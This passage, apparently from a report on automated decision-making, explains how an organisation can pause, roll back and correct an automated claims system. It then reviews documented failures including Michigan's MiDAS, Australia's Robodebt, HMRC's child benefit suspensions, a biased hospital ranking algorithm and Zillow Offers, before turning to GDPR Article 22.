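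A checker can also miss errors because it has the same instructions as the system it checks. If the insurer gives the checker the old policy terms, it will approve every slow-leak payment, no matter how accurate it is or who sells it. Ghanem argues that simple deterministic tools can restore some independence for the faults they cover. A short program that compares the cause of damage on each claim with the current list of exclusions would flag every slow leak that the claim form records as one, but someone would still have to add slow leaks to the list.

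## Stopping the system and correcting past decisions

Suppose the insurer's auditors find that the error rate on the automated path has risen from 1 to 2 percent, and that the rise began 20 working days ago. The system has decided 184,000 claims without a reviewer since then, and about 1,840 more of those decisions are wrong than usual. The cause is the update described earlier, in which the invoice software began to include sales tax, so the model started refusing valid claims. Automatic refusals rose from 150 to 242 a day, and the 92 extra ones are all mistakes.

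The insurer has to respond to the first warning before anyone knows the cause. It has to confirm that the problem is real, pause or narrow the automated path, and move the affected claims to a fallback, the procedure used when the model is switched off. It then has to find and correct the wrong decisions and decide when to restart.

### Pausing before the cause is known

Auditors can confirm a warning quickly if the errors are concentrated in one kind of decision. After the update, wrong automatic refusals rose from 40 of 150 a day (27 percent) to 132 of 242 (55 percent). A random sample of 50 refusals, which three auditors can check in a day, would normally contain about 13 mistakes and now contains about 27, too large a difference to be chance.

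The insurer also has to decide what the system should do during that day. Switching the model off would delay more than 9,000 claims. If a day's delay costs $5 per claim, switching it off would cost about $46,000, which is more than the $18,400 cost of the 92 extra errors.

A narrower pause is much cheaper. The system could go on paying claims and hold every refusal for a person. Reading 242 refusals costs $1,452, and the delay costs another $1,210. If the fault is real and reviewers catch 70 percent of the extra errors, the pause saves about $12,900 a day. In general, a pause is worthwhile when

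*q* > *H* / *L*,

where *q* is the probability that the warning is real, *H* is the daily cost of pausing and *L* is the daily loss that the pause prevents. Counting only the extra errors, the insurer should hold refusals if there is more than about a one in five chance that something is wrong. It doesn't need to wait for the auditors.

People find it hard to stop the system on a busy afternoon, when the warning is vague and stopping is certain to cause delay. With a stop limit, a program automatically pauses part of the system if a measurement crosses a preset level. Chance alone would rarely push the daily number of automatic refusals above about 186, which is three standard deviations above the average of 150. A limit of 186 would have paused the system on the first afternoon after the invoice update, after about 70 extra errors instead of 1,840. A real insurer would need a looser limit,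 because storms and holidays also change the number of refusals. No limit on refusals would have caught the errors on slow leaks, because the system wrongly paid those claims instead of refusing them.

Few organisations seem ready to stop a system quickly. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs. Of these, 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32 percent thought they could do it within an hour. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Some respondents may not have known about a process that exists, but a process unknown to security staff is unlikely to work well in an emergency.

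### Releasing changes in small steps

The insurer could have limited the damage by introducing the new invoice software gradually. If only 5 percent of claims had gone through it, the system would have made about five extra errors a day. Automatic refusals in that group would have risen from about 38 a week to about 60, enough to prompt someone to investigate.

The insurer could also have run the new software in parallel with the old version, processing every claim with both but acting only on the old version's decisions. After one day it would have had a list of 92 claims that the old version paid and the new one refused, and one reviewer could have read them all in two days. No customer would have received a wrong letter. Parallel running can't show how customers will respond to a change, though, because they never experience it.

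A rollout can also expand faster than the evidence about how well it works. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC, the UK tax authority, tried to find people who had moved abroad but still claimed child benefit. The Home Office compared airline records with HMRC's list of claimants. HMRC then suspended payments to people who seemed to have left and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC says its staff decided on each suspension, so these were not automated decisions in the strict sense. But stopping and undoing thousands of suspensions raised the same problems as it would with automated decisions.

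In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a current UK job, which removed about one match in eight before HMRC contacted anyone. Those staff weren't available when the full programme began in August 2025. HMRC judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them and moved it to the end of the process, so the pilot's results no longer reflected what HMRC was doing.

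HMRC opened 268 new enquiries in the week beginning September 8 and 4,599 in the week beginning October 13. Claimants had a month to reply, so the first large batch of replies wasn't due until the programme was near its peak. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, but it opened 5,240 more in the week beginning October 20, the most of any week, before it stopped at the end of the month.

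The quickest repair is often a rollback to the version that worked before. Engineers must first know which part changed. Restoring last month's claims model would not help the insurer, because the invoice software has changed since then and the model has not. Engineers should therefore save the model, prompt, threshold and input software as one set that they can restore together. If a company rents its model, the vendor may have already retired the old version. HMRC had a similar difficulty with its payroll check, which it could bring back only in a simplified version and after training the temporary staff.

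### Why fallbacks fail

If no earlier version works, people or a simpler system must take over. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) shows that such a fallback may have little capacity. On August 28, 2023, the conventional software that processed flight plans for UK airspace received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included the code DVL for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which is also the code for Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut down, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching air traffic controllers.

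A backup system took over, received the same plan and also shut down, because it ran the same software. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800 in a busy period. The main control centre had seven terminals for this, and staff at the second centre had not been trained to enter complete plans. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total. The review found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure, so the automatic stop did protect people.

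The insurer's 17 reviewers can decide 816 claims a day, or 8 percent of the total. The air traffic company also reached about 8 percent of its normal capacity when staff entered flight plans manually. Hiring more people may not solve this. The air traffic company estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to replace 80 percent of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months, and it expected them to make more errors. The review panel accepted that hiring them wasn't justified.

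If a fallback can't handle all the work, the organization needs to plan which work it will handle. The air traffic staff prioritized updating the flight plans of aircraft already in the air. The insurer could have its reviewers handle claims from customers without water or heating, and apply a crude rule to the rest, such as paying every claim below $2,000. Since 97 percent of claims are valid, that rule would be wrong about 3 percent of the time, three times the usual error rate on the automated path. The insurer might accept that for a few days, because these errors would cost it money but wouldn't leave a customer without repairs. If the rule stayed in place for a month, word would spread and dishonest claims would rise.

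Even a modest fallback becomes unreliable if nobody uses it. The insurer may still have its pre-model rules program, but nobody has updated it. The program still treats slow leaks as covered and requires a neighbour's name, which is no longer on the claim form, and the handlers who could work around such problems have left. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study, followed office workers through four days without language models and found gaps in how they worked. An insurer could look for its own gaps by running one branch without the model for a few days each year.

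A backup AI vendor helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the main one. On September 3, 2026, outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the providers had identified no common cause. Claude's problems lasted almost three hours and ChatGPT's a little over two, according to the times in Monitor's Slovenian news report *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026). A delay that long is acceptable for most insurance claims but not for a bank's stolen-card checks.

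A company may also need its vendor to find the fault. The air traffic company's engineers did not contact the software's manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. No single manager had overall responsibility for handling the incident, and the engineers followed a procedure that brought in more specialised help one level at a time. That procedure saves money on ordinary faults, but it needs an exception for failures that affect everyone.

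### What the record of a decision must hold

Stopping the errors does not help customers the insurer has already refused. To find them, the insurer needs records complete enough to reconstruct each decision. The table shows what it might keep for the burst pipe in the kitchen.

| Item | Entry for the kitchen claim | What the insurer can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Photographs, invoice, and the $1,400 that the software read from it | Tell a misread invoice from a bad estimate |
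| Versions | Exact version of the model and the invoice software | List the claims that a faulty version handled |
| Prompt and settings | Full instructions and the policy terms supplied with them | Trace the effect of an edited instruction |
| Output and threshold | Score of 0.74, payment at 0.70 or more | Tell a changed score from a changed rule |
| Action | $1,400 paid, no reviewer | Know who received what, and whether a person looked |
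| Time | Date and time of each step | Match decisions to the date of an update |

Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), say that businesses often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing. Such a log would show that the insurer refused a claim after a score of 0.66, but not why the same claim would have scored 0.74 a month earlier.

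Settings matter even when the model is very simple. In HMRC's pilot, the Home Office looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but in the full programme it looked back five years. The change was unplanned, and because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same, HMRC did not notice the change until after the programme had begun. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would suspend payments for a child born after the parent's time abroad.

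Records also have to be easy to search. HMRC sent a 14-page form with more than 70 questions to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, and later accepted that the form was inappropriate. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how many people had received the form because it couldn't easily extract the data.

When a company rents its model, the vendor holds some of the evidence. Rao and colleagues cite research that found developers, hosting companies and service providers each have only partial information for monitoring a system. They may be unable to combine it, because activity logs can contain personal data and vendors may have promised other customers confidentiality. The insurer can save everything it sends and receives, and it must save the original output because a rerun may not reproduce it. Its contract can require the vendor to name the exact model version with each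 answer and announce changes in advance, but the insurer still won't know what happened inside the vendor's service. Only 43 percent of the people in ISACA's poll were highly confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident.

### Finding and correcting the wrong refusals

Without good records, the insurer would have to read all 184,000 claims. This would take its 17 reviewers about 225 working days and cost $1.1 million, more than the $736,000 cost of all 3,680 errors in those 20 days. Once it knows that the fault caused wrong refusals, it can limit the search to the 4,840 automatic refusals, which the same team could read in six days for about $29,000. If it has also saved the inputs and versions, it can run those refusals again with the sales tax removed. The claims that the system would now pay should include nearly all of the 1,840.

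The insurer could then pay these customers without asking them for anything. A few of the claims may be invalid, but paying them does less harm than making 1,840 people prove their case a second time. HMRC did something similar after it stopped opening enquiries. It ran the simplified payroll check on people whose payments it had already suspended, and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. Others had to send evidence or confirm by telephone that they were eligible. The National Audit Office thinks the telephone option probably lowered the standard of proof, so HMRC may have restored some payments wrongly.

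HMRC had settled about three-quarters of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December, but the rest took much longer. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported in a letter to Parliament that HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of 23,700 closed cases as eligible by July 27, 2026. About three in five suspensions had therefore affected people entitled to the money.

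Paying what was owed doesn't fully repair the harm, because some customers will have borrowed money or gone weeks without a kitchen. HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200. HMRC mostly pays compensation after a complaint, so the low figure, which it pointed to as a good sign, partly measures how many people complained.

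Errors in the customer's favour need different treatment. The insurer should find the slow-leak claims it paid by mistake so that it can correct its accounts and rules. Demanding the money back would punish customers who described their damage honestly and have since spent the money on repairs. Unless the sums are large, the insurer should probably bear the loss.

### Appeals as a remedy and as a warning

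If the insurer had relied on customers to appeal, only 92 of the 1,840 who were wrongly refused would have done so, at the 5 percent appeal rate assumed earlier. The other 1,748 would have received nothing.

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, though they don't separate automated decisions from human ones. Most concern prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Medicare Advantage offers private plans mainly for people over 65, Medicaid serves people with low incomes, and the Marketplace sells individual policies.

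| Type of denial | Share that patients or doctors appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Marketplace, prior authorization, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
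| Marketplace, claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |

The first row comes from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which found that these insurers denied 12 to 18 percent of standard requests. Federal rules don't require them to publish the number of appeals. The figures for claims after treatment come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The figures for nursing facilities come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector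 general (HHS OIG).

An appeal rate of 0.3 percent doesn't prove that customers accept the decisions. In the nursing figures, patients or their doctors appealed 18 of every 100 denials, and the insurers reversed about 17. Nobody reconsidered the other 82, so the share of denials that should have been approvals could be from 17 to 99 percent. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the share below 95 percent. But the inspector general said the results raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

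People have many reasons not to appeal a wrong decision. They may be ill, or the sum may be too small to be worth the effort. Many don't know they can. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40 percent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

The success rate is also hard to interpret. As KFF notes, a reversal may mean that the first decision was wrong, or that the doctor later supplied a document missing from the first request. The rate depends partly on who hears the appeal. When a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the plan to look more carefully. Medicaid and Marketplace plans have no such automatic check. A low success rate could therefore mean that the first decisions were good or that the plan reviewed the appeals carelessly.

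Appeals are more useful as a warning if the insurer records why each one succeeded and groups them by cause. The inspector general grouped denials by the company that issued them. One contractor, naviHealth, had processed half of all requests for nursing care and denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for plans that processed requests themselves. On appeal, the plans reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials. The insurer could group successful appeals by model version and type of damage. If three customers win because their invoices included sales tax, that should be enough for the insurer to start looking for everyone else in the same position.

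Calls can give an earlier warning than formal complaints. Complaints about HMRC's child benefit checks as a whole did not increase during the mass suspensions, but over the four weeks from mid-September, weekly calls from affected claimants rose from 132 to 2,156, and from 4 to 13 percent of open enquiries.

When the insurer searches for errors itself, it reaches customers who would never have appealed, but it finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to look for. Appeals can reveal kinds that nobody had anticipated, such as a heat pump that the model misclassified as routine servicing. The insurer therefore needs both, and it needs to search for similar cases after each successful appeal.

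### Deciding when to restart

A restart can fail if the case that caused the problem is still in the queue. During the air traffic failure, the flight plan that the software couldn't process stayed at the front of the queue. Each time the engineers reconnected the software, it received the same plan and shut down again. The insurer should therefore separate the affected claims from the rest and test the repaired system on them first, without letting its decisions take effect.

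HMRC restarted in March 2026, four months after it stopped. It opened only 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 from late April, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. It also gave people a month to reply before it suspended any payment. By July 27, Marks reported, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. That share could still rise, because ineligible cases took longer to settle in the first round. HMRC still questions many people who are entitled to the benefit. The greater improvement is that these people now usually keep receiving their payments while they complete the paperwork.

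After it repairs the fault, the insurer should keep sending every refusal to a person instead of restarting automatic refusals. Even before the invoice update, 27 percent of automatic refusals were wrong, although the risk score had rated them as safe. That is far above the 4.3 percent error rate at which review saves as much as it costs. Reading all 150 refusals a day would cost $900 and save about $5,600.

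## Documented failures in classification, routing and forecasting

Real public agencies and companies have made many of the same mistakes as the hypothetical insurer. Agencies in Michigan, Australia and the UK misclassified people who received benefits, American hospitals gave extra care to the wrong patients, and a property company lost hundreds of millions of dollars by relying on its price forecasts.

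### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The software compared the wages employers reported with what people had said when they claimed benefits. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, when the two didn't match, the software sent the person a questionnaire, with ten days to answer online or 14 on paper. If no answer came, it recorded that the person had deliberately committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person also said they hadn't meant to give false information. Demands for repayment, a penalty and interest followed automatically, and then the seizure of tax refunds and wages.

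MiDAS used "logic trees", chains of fixed rules that the agency had written, rather than a trained model. These rules could not establish what a person had intended. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, had stopped reading the agency's messages after her benefits ended. The agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty because she hadn't answered a questionnaire.

Some of the mismatches came from bad arithmetic. According to an earlier ruling by the same court, the system averaged a person's income over a quarter and assigned that average to every week. If a woman was out of work for the first eight weeks of a 13-week quarter and earned $6,500 in the last five, her average would be $500 a week, and she would appear to have worked during the eight weeks when she truthfully reported no income.

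The process did not require an examiner to judge intent before the agency accused anyone of fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consultant, had recommended that MiDAS only suggest decisions for an examiner to review. That might not have helped much, because an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval under CSG's plan, and staff who decided fraud cases manually used the same logic trees as MiDAS.

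The automatic findings continued for almost two years. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). The agency's director stopped the automatic decisions around August 2015 because staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. In November, the US Department of Labor found that the practice had violated federal regulations.

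Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the 93 percent error rate quoted earlier came from a review of only some of the cases. The agency later re-examined all 62,784 cases from the period that had led to a fraud penalty and had not been appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

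| Who decided the case | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency therefore reversed about 44,100 findings, or 70 percent. It said that in most of these cases the person had received too much money but hadn't intended fraud. Those people did owe the money back, but they should not have been accused of fraud or penalized.

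The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a further $20 million settlement, which a court approved in late January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The settlement covered only people from whom the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, so it excluded those whose collections began in the system's first 17 months. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

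### Robodebt's averages

Australia's Department of Human Services made the same averaging mistake on a much larger scale, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Its scheme, widely known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, explains that the scheme aimed to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department spread a person's income evenly over a longer period and used the average to calculate the benefits they should have received.

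Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A man is out of work for half the year and correctly receives the full amount for 13 fortnights. He earns A$26,000 in the other half. Averaged over the year, his income is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled him to only A$75. The calculation produces a debt of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total, although he owes nothing.

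Averaging can also miss real debts. A woman who receives the same benefit all year and conceals earnings of A$300 every other fortnight owes A$975. Her income averages A$150 a fortnight, so the calculation finds no debt. A better model couldn't have corrected either mistake from the same data, because an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money.

The method works for people with steady earnings, but people on benefits typically don't have them. An expert who examined it for the official inquiry wrote in The Conversation that stable earnings were unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours, particularly students. The department could have asked for payslips or other evidence of fortnightly income before claiming that anyone owed money. Instead, it left this to the people who received its letters. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report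 unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says some couldn't reply because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Notes on file that should have excluded some vulnerable people or got them more help often lapsed.

People pointed out the error for years. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging in individual cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. If the department had searched for similar cases after each successful appeal, as the previous section recommends for the insurer, it would have found nearly all of the scheme's cases.

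In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the Robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The royal commission's final report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

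### Child benefit and the missing return flights

HMRC's suspensions of child benefit, described in the previous section, also relied on incomplete records. The Home Office searched airline data for claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Airlines supply this data before a flight leaves, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have gone. The search covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could appear to have stayed away. About 800 of the claimants affected lived in Northern Ireland, where people can return by road from the Republic of Ireland.

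The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but couldn't go because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to them about the trip two years later. Other errors were unrelated to these known gaps. A father told The Detail that he flew out of and back into Heathrow for a five-day holiday in Vienna, but HMRC said it had no record of his return.

The Home Office had advised HMRC that travel data alone couldn't determine where someone lived. According to the National Audit Office, the decision to postpone the payroll check came from a workshop in May 2025, attended by operations staff, analysts and policy staff. No senior official had sole responsibility for the programme, nobody formally assessed the risk, and nobody with enough authority had examined the step that failed. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit didn't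 cover how HMRC would use the results.

Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible families to face a "small additional administrational burden". It stopped their Child Benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, which at 2026–27 rates costs a family with two children £44.95 a week.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (61%) | 9,010 (38%) |
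| Eligible, or cleared by the later payroll check | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Not settled by April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

An error rate that attracts little attention in a pilot can cause a national scandal when an agency expands the programme. HMRC considered the pilot a success, although it stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. The rollout had a higher error rate and suspended more than six times as many payments, so ten times as many eligible families lost money.

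The number of ineligible families is uncertain. PublicTechnology (2026) reported that by January 2026 HMRC had found only 1,109 of the claimants ineligible, just under 5 percent. Another 5,600 hadn't responded, and HMRC assumed they had left the country. By April the total had reached 9,010, and much of the increase was probably people who never replied. Many of them may have emigrated, but Michigan also treated a failure to reply as evidence, and some of the people it accused had never seen the questionnaire.

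As calls to HMRC rose, The Detail and the Guardian published families' accounts. When HMRC restarted, it restored the payroll check, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records and stopped investigating people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. It estimates that the first rollout still saved £60 million.

### Patients ranked by cost

Routing errors can be harder to notice because nobody receives a refusal. Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

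The researchers obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year from the previous year's claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

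At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. To measure the effect on access, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the next two candidates were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

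This happened because the software used cost as a stand-in for need. Patients who get less treatment than they need cost less, so software that predicts cost ranks them as needing less help. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why Black patients receive less care, including poverty, discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

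Most of the monitoring methods described earlier would have missed this, because the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have approved the software. To find the problem, the hospital needed to compare the scores with patients' health, separately for each group.

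The doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores. That difference could be due to chance, according to the study's test. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

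| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models might look reasonable to a buyer, but the share of Black patients in the top group is nearly twice as high with one as with another.

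The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. In a test, the manufacturer and the researchers changed the prediction target to a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They hoped to include the change in a later version of the product. Patients who missed out on the programme received no letter that they could appeal against and probably never knew that software had ranked them.

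### Zillow's house prices

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes and resold them. To make an offer, the company had to forecast what the home would sell for months later, and it overpaid if the forecast was too high.

Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought but had presumably agreed to buy. Inman (2021), a property news site, put the home-buying division's third-quarter loss at $422 million. Zillow closed the programme in November 2021 and announced it would cut a quarter of its roughly 8,000 jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to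 investors for $2.8 billion.

Zillow's explanation changed within weeks. In mid-October it paused purchases and blamed a lack of operational capacity. When it closed the programme, chief executive Rich Barton said the risk of getting prices wrong was greater than he had anticipated. Ali Wolf, an economist at another company, told Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021) that "COVID broke our models". This was concept drift, because the same house no longer sold for what past sales implied.

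The other explanation is that Zillow relied too heavily on an uncertain forecast. In a letter to shareholders, which WRAL TechWire quotes, the company said it had meant to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". It also called further expansion too risky and the likely return too low. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* gives both the difficulty of forecasting and the need for capital as reasons for the closure.

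Small forecasting errors can add up to a large loss when a company buys thousands of homes. Suppose forecasts for 7,000 homes are each off by $20,000, or 5 percent. If the errors are independent, overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out, and the total error is typically less than $2 million. If the market falls and every forecast is too high, the loss is $140 million. A person reviewing each offer separately might see nothing wrong.

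Homeowners' choices could also have caused losses, even if the forecasts were right on average. Suppose the company values a third of $400,000 homes at $380,000, a third correctly and a third at $420,000, and offers those amounts. Owners who know what their homes are worth reject the low offers. The company buys the other homes and overpays by $10,000 on average. It could detect this by checking its forecasts on the homes it bought, but not by checking them on all homes.

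The public figures are not enough to separate these causes. The write-down shows that Zillow's forecasts were too high for many of the homes it bought, but its managers decided how many to buy. The company also lacked the capacity to resell homes on schedule, and holding them for longer added to the loss. A limit on the number of unsold homes would have reduced the loss whichever explanation is right.

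### Language models

None of these five systems was a language model. Official findings come slowly. The Michigan court approved the settlement more than eight years after the agency switched off automatic fraud findings. Inquiries into language models that organisations adopted in 2025 may also be years away, so for now the better evidence comes from controlled tests.

Two of the studies described earlier tested language models on routine decisions. In the patient-record audits by Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave about 204 wrong answers out of 750. A hospital that acted on every answer would have had no easy way to identify the wrong ones. In the job market that Kim and colleagues simulated, the failure was visible only in the combined decisions of all the firms, so no firm could have found it by checking its own decisions.

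The advantage of these tests over an inquiry is that the researchers counted successes as well as failures. But the tests affected no patients or applicants, so they can't show whether staff would have noticed the errors or how long it would have taken to fix them.

### What the cases can't show

| Case | Missing check | How long it ran | How it came to light | Size | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
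| MiDAS | Judgement of intent | October 2013 to August 2015 | Staff, appeals, lawsuits, federal review | 85% of software-only fraud findings reversed | Automatic findings ended; refunds and a settlement |
| Robodebt | Evidence of fortnightly income | July 2015 to November 2019 | Tribunals, public criticism, class action | A$1.73 billion in debts, about 433,000 people | Debts reduced to zero |
| Child benefit | Payroll check before suspension | August to October 2025 | Calls, journalists, MPs | 59% of suspended claimants eligible or cleared | Check restored; time to reply before suspension |
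| Care management | Comparison of scores with health | At least 2013 to 2015 | Researchers with access to the data | Black share of automatic selections 17.7%, not 46.5% | New target cut the bias by 84% in a test |
| Zillow Offers | Possibly a limit on unsold homes | Losses in the second half of 2021 | The company's own accounts | $304 million write-down | Programme closed |

These cases are well documented because they went badly, so they can't show how often automated decisions fail. Even within one case, the rate depends on the denominator. The 14,156 families in the child benefit table are 59 percent of those whose payments HMRC suspended, but 0.2 percent of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit. Neither percentage predicts the error rate of another agency's or an insurer's system.

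The selection also favours certain kinds of error, because public cases, like complaints, mostly concern people who lost money and knew it. Courts and auditors can force public agencies to open their files, while private companies face less outside scrutiny. The public learned of Cigna's bulk denials from internal documents, and of Zillow's losses because listed companies must publish their accounts.

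Databases of AI incidents don't remove this bias. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that draws on news reports. Its entry *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* consists largely of AI-generated text linked to news articles. Such a database helps people find cases, but a count of its entries partly measures what journalists chose to cover.

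An automated system's failure also doesn't mean that people would have done better. In Michigan, findings that investigators had looked at were often wrong too. Judging automation fairly requires measuring how well the alternative performs. The bail study described earlier did this, and found that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

HMRC's pilot, which combined travel data with a payroll check by an experienced employee, investigated about 63 eligible claimants for every 100 ineligible ones it found. HMRC's other child benefit checks investigated about 100, because half the people they selected were eligible. The comparison is imperfect, since the other checks look for different problems and the pilot counted people who didn't reply as ineligible.

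The care-management study suggests that a larger improvement is possible. The patients enrolled, mostly on their doctors' decisions, had 3.3 percent of all active chronic conditions in the hospital's data. If the hospital had given the same number of places to the patients the researchers' own model predicted to be sickest, the share would have been 7.6 percent. This simulation ignores practical limits on who could join, such as where a patient's doctor worked.

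## What the law requires when no person reviews a decision

If the hypothetical insurer had customers in Paris, London, Los Angeles and Denver, four sets of rules could apply to the same refusal letter. EU data protection law forbids important decisions that no person has considered, with exceptions. British law now permits most such decisions. California and Colorado focus on what a company must tell people and how they can challenge the result. The EU's AI Act and American guidance for banks focus more on whether a system keeps working properly after launch.

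### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Regulators and the EU's highest court treat this right as a ban, so a company can break it even if no customer has objected.
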